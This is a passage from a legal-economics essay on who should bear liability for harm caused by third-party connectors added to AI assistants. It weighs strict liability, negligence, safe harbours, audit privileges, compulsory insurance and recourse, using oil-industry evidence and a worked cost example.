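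Some American firms have had grounds for this caution. *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks, 2002) describes a 1972 case from Washington State in which an appeals court found enough evidence for a claim that Standard Oil controlled its independent contractors' training, largely because it had given them safety manuals. The paper also cites research by James Rebitzer on the petrochemical industry, where employer liability rules encouraged large firms to outsource safety training and some supervision. They did so even though they were often better at this work than the contractors. An assistant maker that stopped writing safety guidelines for suppliers would be doing something similar.

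### Whether firms really move hazards elsewhere

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied workplace hazards that cause disease many years later. The delay gives a firm time to move the dangerous task to a small company, which may have no money left, or no longer exist, when workers fall ill. Using data on new small firms in the United States between 1967 and 1980, they linked changes in liability in the early 1970s to the arrival of small corporations in risky industries. They estimated that the incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations in the US economy by about 20%.

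That is a large effect to attribute to one cause. New small firms can appear in risky industries for other reasons, such as new technology or changes in demand, and a regression can only control for factors that were measured. The comparison with connectors is also imperfect, since a garage door injures someone at once. But a connector's supplier can disappear much faster than a factory.

The oil industry provides evidence in the other direction. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The act raised federal liability and let states set their own rules. Most coastal states chose unlimited liability. Many people in the industry expected the big oil companies to leave shipping to small operators with old ships and few assets.

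Brooks found that the opposite happened. The table shows the share of crude oil shipped by water within the United States that the major oil companies carried themselves.

| Year | Carried by the majors (million tons) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 55.5 | 27.9% |
| 1989 | 52.4 | 28.8% |
| 1990 | 109.5 | 62.2% |
| 1992 | 109.1 | 67.0% |
| 1996 | 85.5 | 66.7% |

Brooks compared this with the United Kingdom, where the law hardly changed. Between 1989 and 1990, the amount of crude the majors carried on tankers rose 114% in the United States but only 12% in the United Kingdom, and the British increase had disappeared by 1991. Pipelines and railways did not explain the American figures either.

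A simple model in the same article may explain why the two studies differ. A firm can do a risky job itself or hire a supplier who can pay only half the damage. If the firm never has to pay the other half, it hires the supplier, who then takes too little care. But if the chance of having to pay exceeds 70%, the firm does the job itself, because the supplier's carelessness has become too expensive. If the possible damage doubles, that threshold falls to 57%. Higher liability can therefore lead a firm to outsource work if it expects to escape that liability, or to bring work back in-house if it doesn't.

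The oil figures call for caution because the size of the liability and the chance of having to pay for a contractor rose at the same time, and Brooks says he cannot separate their effects. The timing is also a little odd. The Act became law only in August 1990, yet the majors' share had more than doubled for that year as a whole, while their share of the American tanker fleet barely changed until 1993. The companies may have anticipated the law, and Brooks attributes the delay in ownership to the cost of adding and removing ships.

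The major oil companies also took steps that look more like attempts to avoid liability. Many moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, and Texaco removed its name from its fleet of 31 tankers. One entrepreneur offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, for 10 cents a barrel.

The oil study suggests that hard-to-escape liability can lead firms to bring dangerous work back under their own control. An assistant maker, for example, might build its own garage connector instead of relying on a third party's. The consent rule, by contrast, makes liability easy to escape, so it is more like the situation Ringleb and Wiggins describe.

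### Does liability discourage firms from looking?

A firm may avoid investigating a risk even if it cannot shift that risk to anyone else. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the threat of lawsuits will discourage the leading AI developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks. He finds this especially disturbing because society relies on these same developers to discover those risks.

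Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for harm from general-purpose AI models. If a model clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, he would let a victim reach a jury without further proof of carelessness. But he thinks no change to the liability rules can fully remove the incentive not to investigate. He therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check, before anything goes wrong, that developers are investigating their models properly.

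Older research supports part of this. Kraakman describes Jennifer Arlen's 1994 argument about firms whose employees commit crimes. Monitoring employees prevents some crimes, but it also produces evidence of the others. If the second effect is larger, a firm liable for every crime may be better off not monitoring.

Whether this applies to connectors depends on how easily victims can trace the harm. The neighbour knows that a garage door broke her wrist, whether or not the maker tested the connector, but a family whose card details leak may never find out which of its tools leaked them. Suppose all the harm in the example consists of leaks, and victims can trace only one in five without the maker's records. A strictly liable maker that does nothing expects to pay 2 million euros. If it does basic reviews, and its records make every remaining leak traceable, it pays 6 million, so it is better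 off not reviewing.

Scholars who favour strict liability have a partial answer. A firm that is liable only when someone was careless has a strong reason to hide evidence of carelessness. Kraakman explains that this reason weakens if the firm has to pay regardless of fault, but doesn't vanish as long as monitoring makes it more likely that the firm will have to pay at all. Strict liability therefore does little about untraceable leaks.

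Ramakrishnan's worry also seems less serious for connectors than for the models he writes about. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a new model may have to delay a very expensive product, but an assistant maker that discovers a dangerous connector can remove it the same day and lose little. Removing it also prevents later accidents and the lawsuits that would follow. The worry is more serious for complaints that a maker receives but can't easily verify. A maker without a complaints form would have had no record of the two ignored complaints about the garage door. Courts can reduce the advantage of having no record by asking what such a maker should have known.

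### What small suppliers and open connection would lose

Reviews and liability both make connectors more expensive to offer. Under strict liability, the average connector costs the maker about 6,000 euros: 2,000 for the review and 4,000 for the harm the review fails to prevent. The maker will drop any connector that earns it less than that, unless the supplier pays the difference. That is a lot of money for a supplier with 20,000 euros, and a volunteer who gives the software away would probably stop offering it.

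Sometimes that is the right result, because a connector that benefits everyone by 3,000 euros isn't worth 6,000 euros of reviewing and harm. But the maker counts only its own earnings. If users gain 20,000 euros from a connector and the maker earns 5,000, strict liability leads the maker to drop it even though it is clearly worth having. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people. Under negligent selection, the maker would keep this connector, because it pays only for the review.

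Reviews can also reject harmless connectors, which the example has ignored so far. Basic review saves society 4 million euros compared with no review. Rejecting 100 harmless connectors worth 40,000 euros each to their users would cancel that gain. Existing scanners flag many harmless tools, so this is a realistic problem.

Small assistant makers would suffer more than large ones. Reviewing 1,000 connectors costs 2 million euros whether the assistant has ten thousand users or a hundred million. Several makers could share the cost of one review, but any mistake in it would affect all of them.

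A rule that made open connection too risky for makers to offer would hurt people who use open connection well, such as companies that connect their own internal software or programmers who try out new tools. It could also give a large maker an excuse to keep out competing suppliers. I think these losses justify letting makers offer open connection without answering for every tool a user adds. Makers could still limit what an unreviewed connector can do, especially with doors and payments.

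### A safe harbour for review

A *safe harbour* protects a firm from liability if it takes certain precautions. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this the "carrot" and ordinary liability the "stick". AI firms would receive immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure, and could then be more open about their practices.

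For connectors, a safe harbour would remove the maker's fear that reviewing counts as consent. The maker in the example would spend 2 million euros on basic review and owe nothing more. As under negligent selection, the victims would bear 3.6 million after collecting what they could from suppliers, but the maker would know in advance what review was enough.

The effect of a safe harbour depends heavily on who decides what counts as a review. If an automatic scan that costs 100 euros per connector and catches only 10% of the hazards were enough, the maker would spend 100,000 euros and 9 million euros of harm would remain. The standard would also have to require new tests after updates. Even then, a safe harbour gives no incentive to vet to a maker that can already avoid liability by leaving connectors to its users.

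Kraakman describes three other ways to stop liability from discouraging monitoring:

- **A privilege for audits.** Courts could not use the results of a firm's own checks against it. That would encourage makers to look, but the neighbour might lose the evidence she needs.
- **A lower sanction for firms that monitor.** The reduction would offset the extra liability that monitoring brings.
- **A combined rule.** The firm pays for the harm whether or not it was careful, and also faces liability for failing to monitor properly. In the example with the leaks, the penalty for skipping the review would have to exceed 4 million euros to change the maker's choice.

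The combined rule fits the example best because it still compensates victims and gives the maker a reason to vet tools. Its weakness is that a court or regulator has to set the penalty without knowing how many leaks go untraced.

### Compulsory insurance

The law could require each supplier to insure itself for 200,000 euros. Victims would receive full compensation, and each supplier would pay for the harm it could cause through its premium, which would average 10,000 euros before the insurer's costs.

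*Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe it and to weaken care if they can't. If passing a basic review reduces a supplier's risk from 5% to 2%, an insurer that knows about the review can lower the premium from 10,000 to 4,000 euros. The supplier then spends 2,000 euros on the review and saves 6,000 on the premium. If the insurer can't tell who has passed a review, every supplier pays the same premium and nobody has a reason to test. Suppliers would be even less careful than without insurance, because the insurance would also protect their own 20,000 euros.

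Insurers could therefore use the results of an assistant maker's reviews, if the maker was willing to share them. A connector that changes every week is harder to insure, and the insurer would probably need to learn about updates.

Some suppliers would have to give up because they couldn't afford 10,000 euros. Requiring them to own 200,000 euros instead would exclude more, including firms that could easily pay a premium. Shavell similarly objects to minimum asset requirements because a firm may be able to pay for the harm it is likely to cause on average but not for the worst accident.

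The oil industry shows that small firms can sometimes meet such requirements by joining together. After 1990, American law raised the minimum proof of financial responsibility for tankers from $250,000 to $10 million, although the old minimum stayed in force until 1994. Tanker owners threatened to boycott American ports, but nearly all of them stayed, according to Brooks. About 97% relied on guarantees from non-profit clubs in which shipowners insure one another. Suppliers of connectors could form similar clubs. But a programmer has much less to lose by withdrawing a free tool than shipowners had by leaving the world's largest market.

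### Recourse against suppliers

Recourse is the easiest rule to introduce because it mostly exists already, but it doesn't add much in the example. After a basic review, the maker can recover at most 400,000 of the 4 million euros from the 20 suppliers whose hazards it missed. It would choose the same review without that money.

Recourse works better if the maker prepares for it. A maker could require insurance from suppliers whose connectors operate doors or handle payments. It could also hold back part of a supplier's revenue for a few months. Such terms would be unreasonable for a volunteer's timetable connector, and a maker can't impose them on a supplier whose tool the user added by hand.

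Recourse and insurance do little about a supplier who steals, because thieves are hard to find and liability insurers usually refuse to cover deliberate wrongs. Someone has to catch such a supplier's tools before or soon after users install them, so a rule that rewards makers for not looking is harmful in these cases.
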